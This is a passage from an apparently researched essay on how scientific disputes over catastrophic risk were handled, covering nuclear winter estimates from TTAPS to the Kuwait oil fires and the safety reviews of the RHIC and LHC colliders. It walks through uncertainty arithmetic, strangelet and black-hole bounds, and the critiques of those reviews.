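Setting every factor to its highest value gives an answer more than 20,000 times larger than setting every factor to its lowest. Either extreme is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some will be high and others low. The logarithm of the combined error is then the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual logarithms. This gives an overall uncertainty of about a factor of 8 in either direction, and a likely range of 1.5 to 96 Tg. Turco and colleagues thought that about 10 Tg of pure soot was enough to disturb the climate of the whole planet, so the range includes both a minor effect and a disaster.

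Research on one factor barely reduces the overall uncertainty. Knowing the burned area exactly would lower it only from a factor of 8 to about 7. Two competent groups could also easily reach very different estimates. If one group multiplied the central value of every factor by 1.5 and another divided each by 1.5, every individual choice would be reasonable, but the first group would arrive at 137 Tg and the second at about 1 Tg.

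Scientists calculate how much sunlight soot blocks from the *optical depth* of the smoke. This is the mass of soot times the area of light that each gram absorbs (about 7 square metres), divided by the area over which the soot spreads. With the Sun overhead, the share of light that gets through is e<sup>−optical depth</sup>. If the soot spreads evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, 12 Tg gives an optical depth of 0.33 and lets through 72 per cent of the light. Across the likely range of soot, 1.5 Tg lets through 96 per cent and 96 Tg lets through 7 per cent.

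### The first estimates

Crutzen and Birks's estimate was almost as uncertain as this example. In a passage quoted on AZ Quotes, they wrote that smoke would cut the noon sunlight at the ground by a factor of at least two and possibly more than a hundred. They left it to others to calculate how cold it would get.

The group that did so had started by studying volcanoes. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explained that James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA had helped to calculate how much the dust from a large eruption should cool the Earth. The result was usually a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements. Pollack and Toon then joined Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons, and with Thomas Ackerman and Sagan they applied the same models to the smoke and dust of a nuclear war. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*,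 came out in *Science* on 23 December 1983 and is usually called TTAPS, after the authors' initials. Turco had coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* in Physics Today.

The five authors worked through about 50 cases. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, a little under half of what the two alliances possessed. The climate model was one-dimensional, representing temperature and smoke in a single vertical column of air. It had no winds and used annual average sunlight. It also had no exchange of heat between land and sea, so the authors ran separate calculations for an all-land planet and an all-ocean planet.

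On the all-land planet, the baseline war lowered the temperature from 13 °C to about −23 °C, a fall of 36 degrees. Real continents draw heat from the sea, and a rough correction for this halves the fall to 18 degrees. Later writers have cited versions of both figures. In a 1990 article mostly about how well the theory had held up, Turco and colleagues gave the original prediction as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 degrees. A critic's blog post, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), gave it as about −25 °C. Later estimates look far milder than the original prediction if it is taken to be −25 °C, but little changed if it is taken to be a cooling of 10 to 25 degrees.

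One of the 50 cases mattered especially for policy. In it, only 100 megatons, about 1 per cent of the arsenals, fell on city centres, yet the cooling was nearly as severe as in the baseline because cities hold so much fuel.

The US National Research Council issued its assessment, dated 1985, in December 1984. A committee of 18 scientists under George Carrier of Harvard examined a war of 6,500 megatons. Its central case was 180 Tg of smoke, but it considered anything from 20 to 650 Tg plausible. These figures cover all smoke, of which soot is only a part. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, wrote that this report and two others of the time each found nuclear winter "a clear possibility" while warning of large uncertainties.

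The most international of them came from SCOPE, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. Its *Executive Summary* considers a war of about 6,000 megatons and more than 12,000 warheads. After early rain, 50 to 150 Tg of smoke would remain, including about 30 Tg of black carbon. From spring to early autumn, land under dense patches of smoke could become 20 to 40 degrees colder than normal within days, and the monsoon could nearly disappear. SCOPE deliberately looked for a middle ground between the best and worst cases. No bounding argument like the one in LA-602 could settle the question either way, because the outcome ranged from a spell of bad weather under optimistic assumptions about smoke to catastrophe under pessimistic ones.

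### Three dimensions and a milder season

Meanwhile several groups were replacing the single column with general circulation models, which divide the whole atmosphere into boxes and calculate the winds, sunlight and rain in each. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, did some of the best-known work. In these models, winds bring warmer air from the oceans over the land, the smoke is patchy, and the cooling depends on the season. In July there is much sunlight for smoke to block, but a war in winter would cool the ground by only several degrees.

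In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 1986, Thompson and Schneider wrote that the cooling would resemble autumn more than winter. They considered human extinction, which some early accounts had raised, extremely unlikely. They still expected many people in countries far from the war to go hungry, because a brief chill in summer can ruin a crop.

In the later three-dimensional simulations reviewed by Turco and colleagues (1990), smoke released in July lowered average land temperatures between 30 and 70 degrees north by about 5 degrees at an optical depth of 0.3, by 13 degrees at 1 and by 22 degrees at 3. Interpolating to the TTAPS baseline optical depth of about 1.4 gives a fall of roughly 16 degrees. This is fairly close to the 18 degrees that TTAPS implies after the correction for the oceans, though the first figure is for a July war and the second is a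 yearly average. *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict* (Muench, Banta and colleagues, 1988), an Air Force review, likewise found that the newer studies predicted less surface cooling for the same amount of soot, but predicted with more certainty that survivors far from the fighting would suffer.

The models of the 1980s settled a good part of the dispute. Once researchers agreed on the amount, height and optical properties of the smoke, their predictions for the coldest week differed by less than 50 per cent, according to Turco and colleagues. Forest fires also provided some checks on the link between smoke and cooling. In September 1987, smoke from fires lay over the Klamath River valley, on the Oregon-California border, for three weeks, and daytime temperatures there dropped as much as 20 degrees below normal.

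### What stayed uncertain

Researchers made much less progress on how much soot there would be. In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (November 1986), Penner compared the published estimates of each factor and found that they allowed anything from comparatively minor to massive effects on climate.

In 1985 R. D. Small and B. W. Bush calculated that 10 to 100 times less fuel would burn in the forests and fields around rural targets than earlier studies had assumed. SCOPE questioned some of their assumptions and raised their figure about tenfold. Forest smoke mattered less than city smoke, but the main factors for cities were almost as uncertain. TTAPS had assumed that rain would immediately remove 25 to 50 per cent of the smoke. SCOPE used 30 to 50 per cent and called this assumption a major uncertainty in every assessment. Muench and colleagues simulated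 the storm clouds above a burning city five times, and in most runs the rain removed less than 5 per cent of the smoke.

The height of the smoke was also disputed. In the profiles that modellers used, the midpoint of the smoke ranged from 2.8 to 6.5 kilometres up. The lowest profile left 25 to 40 per cent of the smoke safe from rain, while a higher one left up to 60 per cent.

The TTAPS authors revised nearly all these numbers in 1990. They lowered the stock of timber to between a half and a third of the earliest estimates, raised the average amount of soot from each tonne of fuel several times over, and cut the loss to rain to between 10 and 25 per cent. Their most likely case had 5,075 Tg of fuel burning and producing 105 Tg of soot. With a fifth of that lost to rain, the optical depth works out at

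(1.05 × 10<sup>14</sup> g × 0.8 × 7 m²/g) ÷ (2.55 × 10<sup>14</sup> m²) ≈ 2.3,

about double the old value for city smoke. Their own range, however, was 0.24 to 10.4. Even the lowest value would cut average sunlight by about 35 per cent, in their estimate, so they concluded that severe disruption was likely if cities burned.

Turco and colleagues were reassured that the revisions had largely offset each other and changed the predicted effects by no more than a factor of two. This supports the estimates less than it seems to, because when several inputs change by large factors and the result hardly changes, some of the stability is luck. The next revisions may all push the result in the same direction. Turco and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a reliable way to calculate the overall uncertainty, and that the uncertainty about which targets would burn could never be fully resolved.

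Experiments could not fill the gap. In late 1986, the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres (about 2.4 square kilometres) of the Angeles National Forest and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure it (Science Musings, 1986). The fire covered less than a hundredth of the area that one warhead might burn, and the forest contained no plastics, asphalt or oil tanks. The bombing raids of the Second World War had burned whole cities, but over many months, and nobody had measured the smoke.

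### Publicity and the charge of advocacy

The public heard about nuclear winter almost eight weeks before *Science* published the paper and most scientists could read it. Sagan's *Parade* article appeared on 30 October 1983, and the findings were presented at a large conference in Washington over the next two days. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, attributes some of the conference's publicity to reporters who had come back from the American invasion of Grenada with little to write about.

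Citing the TTAPS paper as still "in press", Sagan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that winter for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. This was awkward for the Reagan administration, which was enlarging its nuclear forces and had announced a missile defence programme in March 1983. The administration answered that nuclear winter supported its existing policy of deterrence and missile defence. In a report to Congress, quoted in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war.

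Some scientists accused the nuclear-winter researchers of advocacy. Edward Teller, by then the best-known figure at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer" (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Teller did not deny that the climate might cool but maintained that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember.

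The authors argued in their defence that other scientists had checked the work before the public saw it. They had written a full draft by March 1983, and about a hundred scientists examined the findings at a closed meeting that April. Sagan had accepted in his *Foreign Affairs* essay that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others. In 1990 he and his co-authors also pointed out that climate models with very different assumptions all predicted strong cooling under widespread smoke.

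According to Muench and colleagues, Air Force scientists visited two weapons laboratories and two civilian centres in early 1984 to ask researchers what they thought of the work. The researchers unanimously said that the calculations had been "very responsible". Where data were missing, TTAPS had used middle values, though one could argue for higher or lower ones. The accusation has more force against some of the TTAPS scientists' public statements. Sagan raised the possibility of human extinction, which TTAPS had not calculated.

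The critics had interests too. In *Nuclear winter*, Martin (1988) thought that politics had influenced how much attention the subject received, some of the models' assumptions and the criticisms of the models. Ross sees a division between independent scientists and the weapons laboratories, which stood to gain from larger nuclear budgets. But the two groups were not fully separate in the 1980s. Michael MacCracken of Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, told a meeting in August 1983, before nuclear winter was publicized, that smoke might cool the middle of continents by a few tens of degrees. He later helped to write the SCOPE report.

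By the end of the 1980s, people on both sides had declared the question settled. The physicist Russell Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory had been "laid to rest" (*The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz 1986). Thomas Malone wrote in a 1989 letter to *The Scientist*, headed *Nuclear Winter*, that SCOPE's 300 scientists had "actually resolved" the issue in 1985, by which he meant that the danger was real. The disagreement between two informed people shows that the question was still open.

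### The Kuwait oil fires

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned on television in January that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, who appeared with him, expected rain to remove the smoke within days.

A team led by Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington flew through the smoke in May and June, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning every day. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, and the ground beneath it cooled by several degrees. But the smoke mostly stayed within the lowest five or six kilometres of the atmosphere and did not last long. It had a negligible effect on the world's climate and did not harm Asia's harvests.

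The wells gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. The 4.6 million barrels burned each day weighed roughly 630,000 tonnes, so about 0.5 per cent of the oil became soot. A year earlier, Turco and colleagues had assumed 6 per cent for petroleum, with a range of 3 to 10. Their estimate of 105 Tg of soot included 36 Tg from oil. The Kuwaiti rate would reduce the oil's share to about 3 Tg and the total by almost a third. However, burning wells may be a poor guide to oil fires in a nuclear war, because they spray oil into the air under pressure, which mixes it well with oxygen. A burning storage tank gets less air and makes more soot.

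The fires were a less direct test of how high smoke would rise. Even at the rate Hobbs's team measured, their roughly nine months of burning would have produced only 0.9 Tg of soot, less than a hundredth of the 1990 estimate for a major war. Each well was also a small, separate fire. A burning city would release far more heat in one place within hours, which could carry smoke much higher.

Critics of nuclear winter took the episode as a refutation because Sagan, who had helped develop the theory, had made a forecast that failed. He conceded that he had been wrong about Asia. Supporters replied that little smoke had reached the stratosphere, so the fires had not tested the effects of smoke at that height. Both sides had a point. The Kuwait fires confirmed that dense smoke cools the ground and showed that hundreds of oil fires do not necessarily lift their smoke above the weather, but they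 could not show how high the smoke of a burning city would go.

### Why the work stopped

Johns Hopkins APL (2024) reports that research and debate largely died down after the end of the Cold War. According to Ross, many scientists and officials turned to other subjects for nearly two decades because the Soviet Union had collapsed and treaties were reducing the arsenals, which made a large nuclear war seem much less likely.

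The state of the science probably contributed to the lull in research. Climate modellers had done what they could with the computers of the time. The largest remaining uncertainties were how much fuel cities contained, how it would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody could test at full scale. Narrowing them would have taken years of dull work surveying cities and studying fire physics, for a war that governments no longer expected. Research resumed in the mid-2000s, starting with a hypothetical smaller war between India and Pakistan.

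### Dates for nuclear winter

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Raised | 1982, by Crutzen and Birks |
| First quantified | 1982 for the loss of sunlight, by Crutzen and Birks; December 1983 for temperature, by TTAPS |
| Settled | Still open in 1991. Estimates of the cooling from a given amount of smoke had converged by about 1990, but estimates of the amount had not |
| Time to settlement | None; nine years had passed by 1991 |
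| Reopened | Not applicable, because the question never closed; research resumed in the mid-2000s |

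## Collider safety reviews since 1999

In the summer of 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at record energies. Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about the danger that it might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue that this was not credible, but he also mentioned another hypothetical product, the strangelet, and called a disaster from it "not plausible". Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, suspected that this reply started the alarm, because Wilczek had compared strangelets to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

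Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts that questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media, and that before the end of the month Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. They were Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the machine.

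### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

The four men examined three possible products. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, which is positively charged. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again and repeat the process. Dar and colleagues calculated that a strangelet weighing more than about 0.3 billionths of a gram would sink to the centre of the Earth and might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusually heavy atom.

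*Vacuum decay* could happen only if empty space can exist in several states, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower-energy one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third fear was that a microscopic *black hole*, an object whose gravity nothing nearby can escape, might swallow the Earth from inside.

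Jaffe and colleagues relied on theory alone to assess black holes, calculating that gravity in a RHIC collision would have about 10<sup>−22</sup> of the strength needed to form one. They listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strangelets to be dangerous: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the stable form is negatively charged, and the collisions can make it. They thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two.

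They could put a rough number on the last condition. In collisions at an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS, each extra proton or neutron in a clump had cut the number of clumps to about 2 per cent. Each strange quark was thought to cut it to about 20 per cent. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks. Starting from a pair of particles, which collisions make easily, the yield is

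0.02<sup>18</sup> × 0.2<sup>22</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−46</sup> per collision.

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years, so the chance of making even one such strangelet would be about 2 × 10<sup>−35</sup>. Quark theory does not allow precise calculations of this kind, and the four men trusted it only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude.

### The evidence from cosmic rays

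Cosmic rays, nuclei that arrive from space at high speed, provide a natural experiment. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to study vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions between heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy had happened close enough and long enough ago for their effects to have reached the Earth. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup> on the probability that RHIC triggers vacuum decay. That bound is based on iron nuclei, and it weakens to 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup> for gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays.

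To bound the risk from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere and has iron in its surface. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10<sup>28</sup> times with at least the energy of the AGS. A strangelet made in these collisions would usually move fast enough to break up in the lunar soil, so they assumed that only one in a million survived. Given that assumption, the bound depends on which collisions are considered comparable to those at RHIC.

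| Collisions that count as a test | Effective number on the Moon | Bound on disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Gold on iron, AGS energy | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | None |

The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of safety when natural collisions must resemble the planned ones more closely to count. The reviewers preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies.

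Dar and colleagues worried that RHIC could produce slow-moving strangelets. Its two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet made at the centre of the collision could be almost at rest in the laboratory. One made the same way when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would keep moving at nearly the speed of light and break up. If strangelets form only at the centre of a collision, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe.

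They therefore looked at cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars. If each collision at RHIC has a probability *p* of making a strangelet, a star like the Sun would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* of them. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and over ten billion years the strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* stars a year, in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could add up to half that rate, or 0.0025 a year, so *p* must be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. Over RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions, the risk is therefore below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 2 in 100 million.

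This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed long before a star could form would leave the stars unharmed, yet at RHIC it might live long enough to come to rest and begin growing. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived, but they conceded that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) found further gaps. These gaps affect only the empirical bounds, and Jaffe and colleagues stressed that a gap in a bound does not make a strangelet any more likely.

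The method also gives weaker bounds for more powerful colliders. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva. Applying that factor to the RHIC figure weakens the bound to about one in a thousand. They recommended finding better limits or relying more on theory.

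### Kent's 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent objected that at the bound itself, 500 million years of running would be expected to destroy the Earth about once. He also multiplied the ten-year bound by the number of people alive:

(2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) × (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 120 expected deaths.

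Kent argued that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. A 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll, and he argued that people who dislike risk should regard it as at least as bad. The weakest lunar bound, 10<sup>−5</sup>, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. The 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> bound meets Compton's reported limit of three in a million but not Kent's own standard of 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, which he thought might tighten to 10<sup>−22</sup> if future generations were counted. Álvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

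The true risk could well be zero, so Kent did not claim that 120 people were likely to die. He disputed that the empirical bounds were reassuring enough without the theory, and on that point he was right. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had written that Dar's bound was a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> below what safety required, but a bound 10<sup>8</sup> times weaker would have allowed the certain destruction of the Earth. They had also described lunar bounds as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

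After Kent's criticism, the reviewers recalculated the bounds, making them ten times stronger, and deleted the reassuring descriptions. They now declined to say what risk would be acceptable and based the case for safety on theory. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response but was troubled by the politics. As he understood it, the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the original wording, and in April 2003 Brookhaven was still directing visitors to its website to the unrevised version.

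He proposed that acceptable limits be agreed well in advance, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Brookhaven had chosen its reviewers from physicists in the field, when the machine was almost ready to run. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, which had its own plans for heavy-ion experiments.

Even so, the strangelet question at RHIC was settled in the sense used here. Kent criticised the empirical bounds, but neither he nor any other competent expert defended an estimate of the risk high enough to justify stopping the machine.

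### Black holes that might stay in the Earth

Theory had seemed to rule out black holes even more firmly. Jaffe and colleagues called it "a pipe dream" to expect gravity to matter in any accelerator for the foreseeable future. But some theorists were already exploring the idea that gravity spreads into extra dimensions of space that are too small to notice. Gravity would then be far stronger at tiny distances than it appears, and in 2001 several physicists calculated that the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

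Most physicists expected such black holes to vanish in about 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds through Hawking radiation, a quantum process that makes black holes lose mass. But nobody has observed this radiation, and a few theorists had questioned whether every black hole must emit it. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) therefore assumed that the black holes would not radiate and asked what would happen to the Earth.

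The usual answer was that the Earth had survived more energetic collisions with cosmic rays. If most cosmic rays are protons, they have struck the Earth about 10<sup>22</sup> times with more energy than an LHC collision, compared with about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions planned for the LHC. But a black hole made in the LHC might move much more slowly than one made by a cosmic ray. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so any black hole it makes carries the ray's momentum. If that black hole had no electric charge, it would hit something only about once on its way through the Earth and would fly out the other side. In the LHC, the beams collide with opposite momenta. Most black holes would still leave faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second, but a few might be slow enough to fall back and stay, and the Earth's survival is not evidence that those few would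 be harmless.

Charged black holes do not have this problem, because electrical forces slow them just as they slow other charged particles. The Earth would stop those with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts), and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Both have survived for billions of years. Black holes could therefore be dangerous only if they failed to evaporate but still shed their charge, although the two processes rest on similar quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but went on to assume it.

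### Growth in the Earth and in dead stars

They next calculated how fast a trapped black hole could grow. At first it is much smaller than an atomic nucleus, and it has to pull nuclei away from the electrical forces that hold them in place. Once its reach exceeds the size of an atom, matter flows into it like a fluid. They chose the assumptions that gave the fastest growth, such as treating the solid parts of the Earth as a frictionless fluid.

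The result depends on how far the stronger gravity reaches. If there are six dimensions (the familiar four, including time, plus two extra ones), the stronger gravity can reach a large fraction of a millimetre, and the black hole draws in matter from far beyond its own surface. If there are eight or more, the extra dimensions are smaller than an atom. Beyond that distance the black hole has only ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak for so small a mass, and after a hundred billion years it would still weigh only about 100,000 tonnes. Five dimensions are possible only if the extra one is strongly curved, or "warped".

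| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5, strongly warped | About 300,000 years | Tens of years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Under 1,000 years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | Over 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within about five billion years, so only the first two rows would matter. For these, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop the fast black holes that cosmic rays make. They chose white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack about the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth.

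For the stars they reversed every assumption, using the slowest possible growth where they had used the fastest for Earth. They also allowed for cosmic rays made entirely of iron nuclei, which share their energy among 56 protons and neutrons and so produce far fewer black holes. Even then, every million years cosmic rays hitting a white dwarf would make at least 7,000 black holes of the heaviest kind the LHC could produce. Strong magnetic fields can reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they hit the star, so the two men looked for white dwarfs with weak fields and listed eight. One of them, WD 1236-495, has about 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least a billion years old, so it should have disappeared long ago if dangerous black holes existed.

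A black hole could threaten the Earth before the Sun does only if the stronger gravity reaches further than about 20 nanometres, but white dwarfs rule out any reach above about 1.5 nanometres. Together, the two calculations leave no reach at which a black hole could be such a threat, with a margin of about a factor of 13 in distance. This is a bounding argument based on a natural experiment, and it depends mostly on gravity and the flow of matter at distances where physicists have tested both.

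For eight or more dimensions, Giddings and Mangano added evidence from neutron stars, which are far denser than white dwarfs. Because neutron stars have strong magnetic fields, they considered pairs in which cosmic rays strike an ordinary companion star and make neutral black holes that fly on into the neutron star. The rates are much lower, and the argument requires at least some of the highest-energy cosmic rays to be protons. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano thought the evidence favoured protons, but measurements since then at the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina have pointed to heavier nuclei at the highest energies. This doesn't affect the white-dwarf argument, which had already allowed for cosmic rays of pure iron. The neutron-star argument is now weaker, but it concerns black holes that would need more than 100 billion years to harm the Earth.

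### CERN's review and Plaga's objection

CERN published its own review in June 2008, by John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. It updated a 2003 CERN study and covered black holes, strangelets, vacuum decay and magnetic monopoles. It relied on the work of Giddings and Mangano for black holes and drew on new evidence from RHIC for strangelets. The mix of particles at RHIC matched simple models of a hot gas, in which a cold, fragile lump of matter is unlikely to form, and the LHC's collisions would be hotter still. The review found no danger, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee endorsed it.

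The reviews only partly met Kent's wish for experts with no stake. Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote both the black-hole paper and the review that relied on it. That does not make the calculations wrong, but the two documents provide less confirmation than two independent ones would.

In August 2008 the physicist Rainer Plaga described a case he thought Giddings and Mangano had missed. He assumed black holes that radiate, but slowly enough to survive for a long time. Such a black hole might swallow matter and turn it into radiation fast enough to harm the Earth, or at least the area around CERN, while leaving white dwarfs looking normal. He suggested precautions for running the collider.

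Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks that Plaga's assumptions about how fast the black hole would grow and how strongly it would radiate were inconsistent with each other. Plaga did not accept this, but in 2009 Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, whose model his scenario used, calculated the growth themselves with Sergio Fabi and argued against a catastrophe. The dispute shows that publishing a calculation is useful, because critics can point to specific assumptions and others can check the criticism.

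### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the LHC as their main example in studying argument error, which can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety review normally reports only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, the strongest of the lunar bounds. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million when it does. The total is

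(2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> + 10<sup>−9</sup> ≈ 1.02 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

The possibility of a flaw contributes 98 per cent of the risk. Lowering the bound from 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> to 10<sup>−30</sup> would hardly change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. Nobody has calculated the risk that remains if the argument fails, so a critic can choose a number that makes almost any activity look unacceptable. The formula is more useful for showing what kind of extra work helps. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term drops to 10<sup>−12</sup>. Kent warned, however, that the theoretical and empirical arguments about strangelets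 are not independent, because the empirical bounds also use theory.

The Brookhaven episode contains errors of two of these kinds. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes in accelerators. Jaffe and colleagues also made an arithmetic error. They estimated the strength of gravity using a mass of 10,000 GeV (billion electronvolts) and a size of 10<sup>−15</sup> centimetres. Their formula gives about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup> for those inputs, but they printed 10<sup>−22</sup>, which is more than ten billion times too large. The error overstated the danger, and the margin was so wide that it made no difference, but the four reviewers missed it in both the original and the revised version.

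### What survival can prove

In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed the problem that survivors will always find their own planet intact, however rare survival is. This weakens Hut and Rees's bound on the risk of vacuum decay, because the bound relies on our existence. Astronomers cannot look for vacuum decay elsewhere either, because it would reach us at the same moment as the light from it.

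Tegmark and Bostrom found a way round the problem in the age of the Earth. If catastrophes reach a given place once every *T* years on average, the chance that it escapes for a time *t* is e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. The number of observers on planets that formed at time *t* is then proportional to

(number of planets formed at *t*) × e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. If catastrophes strike a given region every billion years on average, a group of planets that formed three billion years after another group of equal size would have e<sup>−3</sup>, or 5 per cent, as many observers. If they strike every 300 million years, it would have 0.005 per cent. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than most planets of its kind, which would be unlikely if catastrophes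 were frequent. Using estimates of when planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes occur less than once in a billion years.

This is enough for colliders. At a rate of one catastrophe per billion years, about 14 would have reached any given place since the Big Bang. Hut and Rees had in effect assumed no more than one, so their bound for gold at RHIC weakens by a factor of about 14, from 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup>.

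The Earth's late formation does not help rule out strangelets or black holes that destroy one planet at a time, because a planet that forms late has no more time in which to be destroyed than one that forms early. The evidence against these dangers comes instead from the Moon, white dwarfs and the supernova rate, since people on Earth could have seen the Moon or other stars destroyed and survived.

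### The courts and the running record

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in August 2008. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in February 2010, holding that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough to show a danger. None of these courts decided between competing calculations, so their rulings are not evidence about the physics.

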